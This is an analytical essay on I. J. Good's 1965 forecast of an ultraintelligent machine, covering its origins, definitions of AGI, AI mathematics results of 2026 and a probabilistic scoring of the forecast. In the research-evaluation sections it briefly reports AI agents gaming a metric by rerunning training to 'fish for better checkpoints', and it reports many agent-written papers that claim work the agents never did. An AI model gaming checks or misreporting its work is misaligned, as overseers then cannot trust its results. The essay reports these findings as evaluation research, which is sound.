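# I. J. Good's 1965 forecast of an ultraintelligent machine: its date, its argument and its record after sixty years

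## What Good wrote in 1965 and what Solomonoff added in 1985

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which machines design ever better machines and human intelligence falls far behind. The British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009) named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human being at every kind of intellectual work. He thought it more likely than not that people would build one before the end of the twentieth century, and that they would need to invent nothing after it. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) put a similar acceleration into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In his equations, the combined size of the human and artificial research community goes to infinity at a finite date, which he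 called the infinity point.

No ultraintelligent machine had been built by the end of 2000. That settles one of Good's claims but leaves open the others, which don't depend on the date.

### Good and his paper

Good took his doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941, then went to Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where he worked in Hut 8 with Alan Turing. Banks (1996) describes him as the main statistician in teams led by Turing and later by others. The work used some of the earliest electronic computers. After the war, according to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), he followed Turing to the University of Manchester, then returned to British intelligence, where much of his work remains secret. In his spare time he worked on Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Most statisticians of the time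 avoided it. In 1967 he moved to Virginia Tech and advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Good was a statistician, and when he wrote that something was "more probable than not", he had already studied for twenty years exactly what that phrase commits a writer to.

People cite the paper under more than one year. It grew out of two talks, one in October 1962 at a University of California conference on biocommunications and one in January 1963 at a meeting of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' society. Good finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. The paper appeared in volume 6 of the book series *Advances in Computers*, which has a 1965 copyright according to Virginia Tech's catalogue entry for a later reprint of Good (1965). At least one bibliography lists it as Good (1966). May 1964 is the most useful date for judging the forecast,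 because Good reports no changes after that.

Most of the paper is about the brain. About forty of the fifty-odd pages before the reference list cover communication, recall and meaning, and twenty of those cover one theory of how nerve cells store them. Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that a thought corresponds to the joint activity of a large group of neurons, a "cell assembly". He added subassemblies, smaller groups that several assemblies can share. After an assembly falls quiet, some of its subassemblies keep reverberating for a while and help to set off the next related thought. In this theory, the meaning of a sentence lies in the subassemblies it leaves active. Good wanted such a theory because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network, and thought its designers would have to understand the brain or human thought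 better than anyone did in 1964.

The argument that made the paper famous fills one paragraph of its second section. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good found it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction.

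Good gave the date some forty pages after that paragraph, in the conclusions, without a calculation. He put the word "conclusions" in quotation marks and called them "primarily the opinions of the writer", as he thought they had to be at so early a stage. Whether or not the theory of subassemblies was right about memory, it could not be used to work out how many years the machine would take.

### Six claims

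Put together, the two passages contain six claims that can be true or false separately:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of 2000.
2. The machine will surpass people in all intellectual work.
3. It will be able to design better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion will follow.
5. People will need to invent nothing more (the last-invention claim).
6. The machine will be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control (the docility proviso).

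Good treated the claims differently. He gave claim 1 a rough probability. Claim 2 is part of his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, so it must be true of any such machine, but it's possible that nobody will ever build one. He deduced claim 3 from claim 2. He allowed no doubt about claim 4, using the word "unquestionably". That word is striking because he made his career measuring doubt, and he gave less argument for claim 4 than for any other.

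Claim 6 is a condition on claim 5. In the famous paragraph, Good said the machine would be the last invention people need to make if it was docile enough, but he didn't predict that it would be. In his conclusions he repeated the last-invention claim without the condition. A reader who knows only that later sentence will think his forecast was stronger and more optimistic than the one he argued for.

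### Where the idea came from

The worry that machines might overtake people is much older than the computer. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) starts with Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. In Butler's version people improve the machines, while Good's argument depends on a machine that does the improving.

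The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to Good's argument in September 1948, in a lecture on the theory of automata, or self-operating machines. He noted that living things reproduce without becoming simpler, whereas a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that when machines build machines, each generation must be simpler than the last.

Von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, showed how a machine could in theory avoid the decline. In his design, large numbers of simple parts float in a reservoir. One device builds whatever a set of instructions describes, and another copies instructions. A controller has the first device build a machine and the second copy the instructions, then inserts the copy into the new machine. If the instructions describe the whole arrangement, it reproduces itself. If they also describe another machine,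 it builds that too. Von Neumann concluded that automata below a certain level of complication can only make simpler automata, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even construct "higher entities".

Von Neumann went further in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. In the text, published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he described a "critical size" above which automata building other automata "can become explosive", each producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, but warned that these ideas would stay vague until somebody properly defined complication. He was discussing construction from parts, and offered no view about when, or whether, such machines would outthink people.

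Turing supplied the idea that machines would outthink people. In a Manchester lecture of about 1951, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, he described ways computers might learn. lukeprog quotes him as saying that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In Turing's account, machines improve by learning, and none of them designs another.

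Good joined the two ideas in a lecture at IBM on 17 December 1958, which the company printed in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. On the last page, he supposed that engineers had designed a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, and had set it to design a better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought this could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

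Good also used the phrase "critical size". He thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it came near that size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt. It is hard to say whether he took the phrase from von Neumann, since nuclear physicists used it too.

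Between 1959 and 1965 Good changed what he assumed about the first machine. In 1959 it only had to be "good enough" at designing machines, but by 1965 it had to surpass humans at everything. The stronger assumption makes the deduction simple, since "everything" includes machine design, but an intelligence explosion seems to require much less.

### Solomonoff's version

Solomonoff, like Good, spent decades defending probability in a field that preferred other approaches. He studied at the University of Chicago, where the philosopher Rudolf Carnap taught him probability. In 1956 he was one of about ten people at the Dartmouth summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, and the IEEE Information Theory Society Newsletter (2011) notes that he stayed for the whole summer. His main achievement, in 1960, was algorithmic probability, which assigns a probability to any sequence of symbols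 according to the computer programs that could produce it, giving short programs more weight than long ones. His widow, Grace Solomonoff (2026), recalls in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that students fell asleep in his lectures or left by the side door.

In 1985 Solomonoff added a series of milestones, from a general theory of problem solving to a machine with many times the capacity of all computer scientists combined, and estimated the time between them. He also added a model in which a larger research community lowers the cost of computing faster, and cheaper computing enlarges the community.

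Solomonoff's 1985 paper has four references, none of them to Good. Its machines are also less capable than Good's. Each needs only about one person's problem-solving ability in a few fields, such as mathematics and science, and the acceleration comes from having thousands of them. Grace Solomonoff calls the infinity point an early version of the "Singularity" that Ray Kurzweil later popularised.

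### How a feedback loop can grow

In a feedback loop, the result of a process becomes one of its causes. With savings, for example, interest increases the balance, and the larger balance earns more interest. In the loop that Good and Solomonoff had in mind, research produces better machines, which then do research themselves.

Whether such a loop runs away depends on how strongly the rate of growth responds to the size already reached. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles in the first four years. The table shows its size over eight years under three rules.

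| Years | Growth proportional to the square root of size | Growth proportional to size | Growth proportional to the square of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 4 | infinite |

The middle rule gives exponential growth. The quantity doubles every four years, whatever its size, so it eventually exceeds any fixed limit but is finite on every date. Under the square-root rule, the loop still speeds up growth in absolute terms, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

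If the growth rate is proportional to the square of size, each doubling takes half as long as the last. When the first doubling takes four years, the next takes two, then one, then six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight years. Size after t years is 1/(1 − t/8) times the starting size, which grows without limit as t approaches 8. Solomonoff's equations behave this way, but he did not believe that the number of researchers would literally become infinite. He remarked that infinities of this kind usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid.

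Good gave no equation for his "explosion", and the word fits more than one of these curves. An ordinary chemical or nuclear explosion grows roughly exponentially and stops when the fuel runs out. His argument requires only that machines far surpass people, and exponential growth with a short doubling time would also produce that result.

### Timing, generality and recursion

Behind the six claims lie three assumptions, and the forecast could have gone wrong at any of them.

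The timing assumption, which corresponds to claim 1, is that people could build the machine by the end of 2000. If an ultraintelligent machine arrives decades late and everything else then goes as Good described, only this assumption will have failed.

The generality assumption is that one machine would surpass people in all intellectual work, including the design of machines. Good made this part of his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, so he never had to ask what would happen if machines became far better than people at some kinds of thinking but stayed worse at others. In that case there might be no ultraintelligent machine, but machines might still be good enough at designing machines to start the process he described in 1959.

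The recursion assumption is that machines able to design better machines would make progress run away. Claim 4 depends on this assumption, and the last-invention claim depends on claim 4. The assumption could fail even if machines were very good at designing machines, because each improvement might take so much more effort than the last that the doublings came no faster, as in the left-hand column of the table.

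We can check only the first of these directly against the calendar, and a missed date has more than one possible explanation. Good may have misjudged how fast engineering would advance, or he may have specified a more general machine than anyone was on the way to building. Solomonoff's model helps separate the questions because it keeps the recursive improvement, doesn't require a machine that is best at everything, and reaches infinity well after 2000.

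## What counts as an ultraintelligent machine, and whether one exists

Read literally, Good's definition fit no machine in early December 2026. By then an AI system had helped to prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years, but experts had rejected research papers by similar systems, judging them well below standard. How far short the machines fell depends on how one reads the definition, a single sentence that Good never expanded.

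### The wording

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By "man" he meant any human being. Most of the other words in the definition are open to interpretation.

Good didn't say how much better a machine must be to "far surpass" people. In chess, ratings could measure the gap, because they predict results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points in their games, and a player rated 800 points above should score about 99%. Few other kinds of thinking have such a scale, and in some a person can already perform perfectly. A machine can't far surpass a bookkeeper whose sums are already correct, except by doing them faster or more cheaply. Good probably intended speed to count, since he expected the machine to translate languages and perhaps "generate fine prose and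 poetry at high speed".

"Can" refers to capacity, which may differ from what the machine has done. Good wondered in passing whether some whales were ultraintelligent, because they have about three times as many neurons as people. The difference matters in practice for present AI, because a model's results depend on the software around it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores for the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The higher score seems the right one for judging what a machine can do.

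"All the intellectual activities" is harder to define. Good mentioned language, teaching, scientific imagination and the design of machines, but gave no list. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites eleven works that dispute what "intelligence" and "generality" mean. Even with that dispute unsettled, some activities are clearly intellectual but very hard to score, such as judging whether a scientific question deserves a year's work.

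### Better than whom?

On the literal reading of Good's definition, called here the subject-by-subject reading, an ultraintelligent machine must be far better than every person at every activity, including the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at fiction. No human has come near this standard.

A looser reading is that the machine is better overall than any one person. Suppose a mathematician scores 9 out of 10 for mathematics and 3 for fiction, a novelist scores 2 and 9, and a machine scores 7 and 7. The machine has the highest total, with 14 against 12 and 11, though each person beats it in their own field. The result also depends on how much each skill counts. If mathematics counts three times as much as fiction, the mathematician beats the machine by 30 to 28.

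A stricter definition would require the machine to outperform whole communities of experts. This goes beyond Good's words, "any man", but his next step, that the machine could design better machines, seems to need it. Large teams design modern computers, and a machine that outdid every engineer individually might still design worse machines than a company with ten thousand engineers. Copying the machine would close the gap if copies were cheap, but Good was thinking of a single, extremely expensive machine. Solomonoff assumed thousands of cheaper ones.

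### Human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence

Human-level AI usually means a machine that does about as well as people across most intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly the same, but people who use the term differ widely on how capable the machine must be. The table compares Good's term with two definitions of AGI, both from founders of what is now Google DeepMind, and with the term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014).

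| Term | Range of tasks | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Shane Legg) | The kinds of thinking people can typically do | An ordinary person |
| AGI (Demis Hassabis) | The full range of human cognitive abilities | People, including the greatest scientists |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | "Virtually all domains of interest" | Greatly exceeds people |
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | All intellectual activities | Far surpasses every person |

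Hassabis has proposed a test that Kanchwala calls the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A machine could do everything an ordinary person does and still fail this test, so Legg could announce AGI years before Hassabis did. A machine that passed would have matched Einstein at physics, which is less than Good required.

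Bostrom's "superintelligence" is the term nearest to Good's. The main difference is that Bostrom's definition includes the word "virtually", which allows exceptions. A machine that surpassed everyone at everything except judging poetry would be a superintelligence but would not meet Good's definition.

These differences explain part of the argument over whether AGI has arrived. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that it had, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of GPT-6 Astra that "I do think we're there". According to the AGI Society, neither man gave a definition or a test, and researchers have no generally accepted test. One proposal, from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, would require a system to complete eight of ten very different tasks. Hassabis and Legg were still forecasting AGI after these announcements. In November Legg gave even the minimal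 version a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

### A chess champion, a human equal and a team

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Later chess programs far surpass every human player but can do no other intellectual activity, so they don't meet Good's definition on any reading that requires a machine to surpass people at "all" intellectual activities.

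Good liked chess programs because they shed light on artificial intelligence without being too hard to write. But he worried that a program might beat a grandmaster with an opening trap stored in its memory, which he thought would be "a hollow victory". To prevent this, he proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions. People who test AI now have the same worry on a larger scale, because the answers to a test may be in a model's training data.

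A machine that only equals people at everything isn't ultraintelligent either. B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that such a machine would indeed be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build it could get ultraintelligence "at double the cost", though he didn't say why doubling would be enough.

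It also matters which people the machine equals. A machine that matched the best person in every field would surpass every individual overall, because nobody is the best at everything, but it would not surpass the best person in any one field. If it did the work a thousand times faster, a reader who counts speed might call it ultraintelligent.

A large team of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps, might count as an ultraintelligent machine. Good imagined a machine with several parts, a neural network working closely with an ordinary computer and an information-retrieval system, so there is no obvious reason to exclude a thousand models that share their files. Bostrom likewise counts a large enough group of reasoners as a possible superintelligence. But the team should at least work as a unit, because a person who has to decide which system gets which task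 is supplying some of the intelligence.

The remaining case is a system that proves famous theorems but does other work unevenly, and by late 2026 it was no longer hypothetical.

### Mathematics in late 2026

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he said he had found "working with Claude", the company's AI model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He released it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The proof ran to 17 million lines, and Williams thinks that is probably more Lean than people had ever written (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians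 confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

Measured by the result, this passes even the community reading, since the whole profession had failed for 167 years. But MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together. Good had expected such collaboration. He wrote that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines working very closely together, with the machine contributing speed and accuracy and the person imagination. In Alpöge's account, Claude also contributed some of the imagination, by making a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

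Nobody has yet explained the proof in a form people can read. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Exposition is also an intellectual activity, and Good had it in mind, because he expected the machine to be able to teach its instructor rapidly.

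OpenAI's results show less human guidance. The company gave a committee of five experts an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a famous prize problem; the other half concerns the "mass gap", the minimum energy of the theory's particles. The committee held the material back while checking it. The proof checker Lean could settle whether the proof was valid, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found it harder to tell "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's original formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also complained that OpenAI hadn't properly credited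 the earlier work behind the proof.

On 4 December OpenAI followed with a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that every space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously, without tearing, also matches it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) distinguishes the Lean proof, which covers one counterexample, from the broader claims in the six accompanying papers, including the claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

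One of the two routes to the result uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison had defined with two colleagues as a research mathematician. The machine therefore finished work that people had begun, which is also how most human mathematics gets done. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted to see the programme succeed. This route had no Lean proof yet, and Morrison invited readers to use their own AIs to find one.

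These are the most famous of many cases. One OpenAI release in October contained 377 proofs, according to a headline in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems.

No single machine did all this. The AGI Society makes this point about OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model produced the proof, and the less capable GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. Good's definition concerns one machine, so combining Claude's theorem with OpenAI's does not satisfy it.

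GPT-6 Astra's other scores were lower, at 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of using computers), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without a comparison with people, low scores don't prove that people would do better, since a benchmark can be hard for everyone.

### Where people still do better

In all the successes in mathematics, somebody could check the answer. Lean, for example, accepts a proof or rejects it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like these and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can mark the result.

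The best evidence for this wide gap comes from a test in which people and machines worked on the same questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each paper, they gave an agent the research question, six days, 3,000 dollars of model use and further money for computing. One question was about controlling a chatbot's personality and the other about detecting failures in a type of neural network. The agent could not look up the findings because they hadn't been published. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

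The agent did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, with reviewers scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, but then dismissed its ideas based on small or artificial datasets. It dropped its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half its model budget unspent.

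Other AI programs reviewed the drafts dozens of times and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats. This is evidence against the hope that a team of agents will make up for whatever a single agent lacks, at least when all the agents have similar weaknesses.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The choice of software could also matter. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* report, mentions experts who think tighter controls around the model would fix some of the problems. Kirgis and colleagues had tried one alternative, running GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software on one of the questions, and saw nearly all the same failures.

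Results in other fields are similar. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists at American national laboratories for unpublished follow-ups to their own work and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine frontier agents wrote 15 papers each, in subjects from plasma physics to materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that didn't match its own records.

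Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, separate study design from the choice of research question, two skills that these tests combine. They compared the newest models of November 2026 with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. This weakness is narrower than the earlier tests suggest, and it may not last. They also cite an analysis in which AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline.

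The length and messiness of a task don't seem to be the main obstacles for AI agents. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store, which took many steps and Apple's approval. The agent needed human help once, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. But the task still had a clear finish, which was the app's appearance in the store.

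Whether an ultraintelligent machine exists therefore depends on how Good's definition is read. On the subject-by-subject reading, a machine fails if some people still do better at even one kind of intellectual work, and some still did better at open-ended research when these researchers ran their tests. The answer is less clear on the overall reading. No individual could match a system like GPT-6 Astra across mathematics, programming and languages, so someone who gave equal weight to a long list of subjects could reasonably say that it already surpassed any one person, but someone who cared mainly about carrying an original project from question to conclusion would disagree. On the community reading, machines had met the standard in parts of mathematics, sometimes with human help, but nobody had shown that they met it in every subject.

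### Whether "all" is necessary

Good used the word "all" only to deduce that the machine could design better machines, and he had made the argument without it in his 1959 lecture. A machine that designed better machines than any human team but couldn't write a decent poem would start the same loop, and might well design a successor that could. Full generality is sufficient for Good's argument but may not be necessary. If it isn't necessary, the failure of the generality assumption as he stated it does little to weaken the rest of the forecast.

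The main reply is that designing better AI may not be a speciality in the way chess is. The rules of chess define winning, but an AI researcher has to decide what counts as an improvement, choose which ideas deserve scarce computing time, tell a real gain from luck and notice when an approach is hopeless. These are close to the abilities that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking, and few of these tasks have answers that a computer can mark. A machine that could do them all might be close to being good at everything.

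An experiment by the research group Epoch AI shows how such a project can go wrong. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked for a new way to train language models. They compared the results with a recently published human method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous count, or 15% after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5 made no real gains. It repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which its notes described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

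Carrying out an idea was evidently an obstacle as well as judgment, even when a system didn't have to invent the idea. Owen and Bye also tried GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models whose training data probably included the published method, and these still failed to match it. OpenAI's own figures are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models.

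Still, a computer can score some AI research, for example by measuring how quickly a small model trains. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat human experts at improving such scores. If most progress in AI came from many small gains like these, machines could drive it without much skill at choosing research questions. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that such gains would be enough, because an agent can't choose its hypotheses or realise that it should start again just by raising a fixed score. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast" and expect to repeat their test as models improve.

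People could also keep supplying the judgment themselves, but that would limit the gain in speed. If human judgment took up a tenth of the time in each project and machines did the rest instantly, research would go ten times as fast. For research to go any faster, the machines would have to take over some of the judgment too.

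## "More probable than not, within the twentieth century": scoring the date

Near the end of his 1965 paper, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not that, within the twentieth century," people would build an ultraintelligent machine, "and that it will be the last invention that man need make", because it would lead to an intelligence explosion. The full sentence appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

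The sentence joins two claims, and "more probable than not" applies to both together. Two claims can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone, so Good must have thought the machine at least as likely as the pair. How much more likely depends on how sure he was of the last-invention claim. If he gave it an 80% chance once the machine existed, because some machines might not be docile, he needed to give the machine itself more than 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If he was certain of it, anything over 50% was enough. The wording suggests he was certain, since he left the docility proviso out of this sentence.

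The forecast's deadline was 31 December 2000, and by then no machine met Good's definition on any reading. Computers had beaten the world chess champion and did arithmetic better than anyone. But no program could read a newspaper article and discuss it as well as an ordinary adult, so machines were far from meeting even the loosest reading, which requires being better overall than any one person. The joint forecast was therefore false. The last-invention claim by itself remains untested because nobody has had an ultraintelligent machine.

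### What one miss is worth

If a forecaster with perfect judgment gives 51% to each of a hundred unrelated events, roughly 49 of them will not happen, so one miss at those odds is very little evidence about a forecaster's judgment.

The machine's failure to arrive by the end of the century is some evidence against Good's forecast. Suppose Good gave it a 51% chance of arriving by then, and a sceptic in 1964 gave it 10%. Good then gave a 49% chance to what actually happened and the sceptic gave it 90%, so the outcome favours the sceptic by about 1.8 to 1. Someone who trusted the two equally in 1964 should now favour the sceptic by about 65% to 35%.

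The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Good never gave a number, so his score depends on what probability he meant by "more probable than not".

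| Probability Good might have meant | Score, with no machine by the end of 2000 | Score if people had built one |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 52% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q. In 1952 Good had proposed a different rule, based on the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Under that rule, anyone who had called the machine certain would have received an infinite penalty.

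If Good meant 51 or 52%, his forecast scores slightly worse than a 50% forecast would. A critic who calls it badly overconfident has to assume that he meant something like 90%, and a statistician would be unlikely to describe that as "more probable than not".

A forecast can be badly wrong and still have been reasonable when it was made. In their proposal, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop expected rapid progress from a summer's work. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged this forecast wildly inaccurate, but thought it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time.

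### If the chance were the same every year

The machine didn't arrive in the next quarter of a century either. The simplest way to judge whether the longer wait counts against Good is to assume that the chance of someone building the machine was the same each year that it remained unbuilt.

Good finished his paper in May 1964, 36.6 years before the end of 2000. A 50% chance over that period works out at about 1.9% a year. The probability that there is still no machine after t years is then

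(1/2)^(t/36.6).

By early December 2026, 62.6 years had passed. Under the formula, someone who held this view in 1964 should have expected a 31% chance of no ultraintelligent machine by then, so the outcome is unremarkable. The chance falls to 13% if Good meant a 70% probability of the machine by the end of 2000, and to 2% if he meant 90%.

A constant chance is unrealistic, though. It makes the machine as likely to appear in 1965 as in 1999, although computers improved enormously in between. The date by which the machine had even odds of appearing would also stay 36.6 years away, however much AI improved. At the start of 2001 that date would have been in 2037, and in December 2026 it would be in 2063.

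If engineers learn as they go, the yearly chance should rise. Suppose it rose in proportion to the time since May 1964 and still added up to 50% by the end of 2000. The chance of no machine by December 2026 would then be 13%, less than half the earlier 31%. But the estimated yearly chance can also fall, because nobody knew in 1964 how hard the problem was. Each year without a machine is some evidence that the problem is very hard, which makes a machine the next year less likely. The 31% is therefore a rough guide, and reasonable estimates could be a good deal higher or lower.

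### Good's other dates

In his IBM lecture, six years before the 1965 paper, Good allowed that the problem might be very hard. He guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that people managed it within a hundred years at all. He thought success within a hundred years was "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the passage in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project.

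Dividing and multiplying twenty years by one and a half gives a range of 13.3 to 30 years. Counted from June 1959, when IBM printed the lecture, that range runs from late 1972 to mid-1989. It allows ten years for delay but less than seven for early success, which suits projects that can overrun by far more than they can finish early.

The condition on Good's 20-year guess matters more than its range. If he gave success within a century a 55% chance, he gave a 45% chance to no success before 2059, and the 20-year guess applies only to the 55%. If the factor of one and a half was one standard deviation, about two thirds of the conditional probability would lie inside the range and about 96% would fall before 2001. His overall chance of success in the twentieth century would then be about 53%. Good may therefore have held nearly the same opinion in 1959 as in 1965, although the 1959 guess looks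 much bolder.

Good gave a more specific date in 1970. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good 1970), he predicted an ultraintelligent machine only "within a few decades", but Muehlhauser found the date "c. 1994 ± 10" on page 69.

| Date of the statement | What Good expected | When | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | About 1972 to 1989, if within a century | 20 years |
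| May 1964 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by the end of 2000 | At most 36.6 years for even odds |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004, centred on 1994 | 24 years |

Muehlhauser describes the 1970 date as a retreat, which is true compared with 1959, since the central date is fifteen years later. But the 1970 date seems bolder than the 1965 forecast. If Good's ten years were one standard deviation of a bell curve, he gave about a 74% chance to a machine by the end of 2000, for a Brier score of 0.55. If he meant a range with a 90% chance of containing the true date, the chance was about 86% and the score 0.73. Critics who think Good was overconfident would therefore do better to cite the 1970 paper. However, he may still have meant the date to apply only if people succeeded within a century, as in his earlier forecast. If that condition had a 55% chance,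 the 74% falls to about 41%.

The 1959 target was also looser than the later ones. The leading AI models of 2026 run on artificial neural networks and more than a billion people use AI, so "a really useful artificial brain" fairly describes them. But they came more than thirty years after the forecast range ended.

### What Good's contemporaries expected

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known forecast of the period when he predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The line is usually dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser traced it to 1960, so its deadline was 1980.

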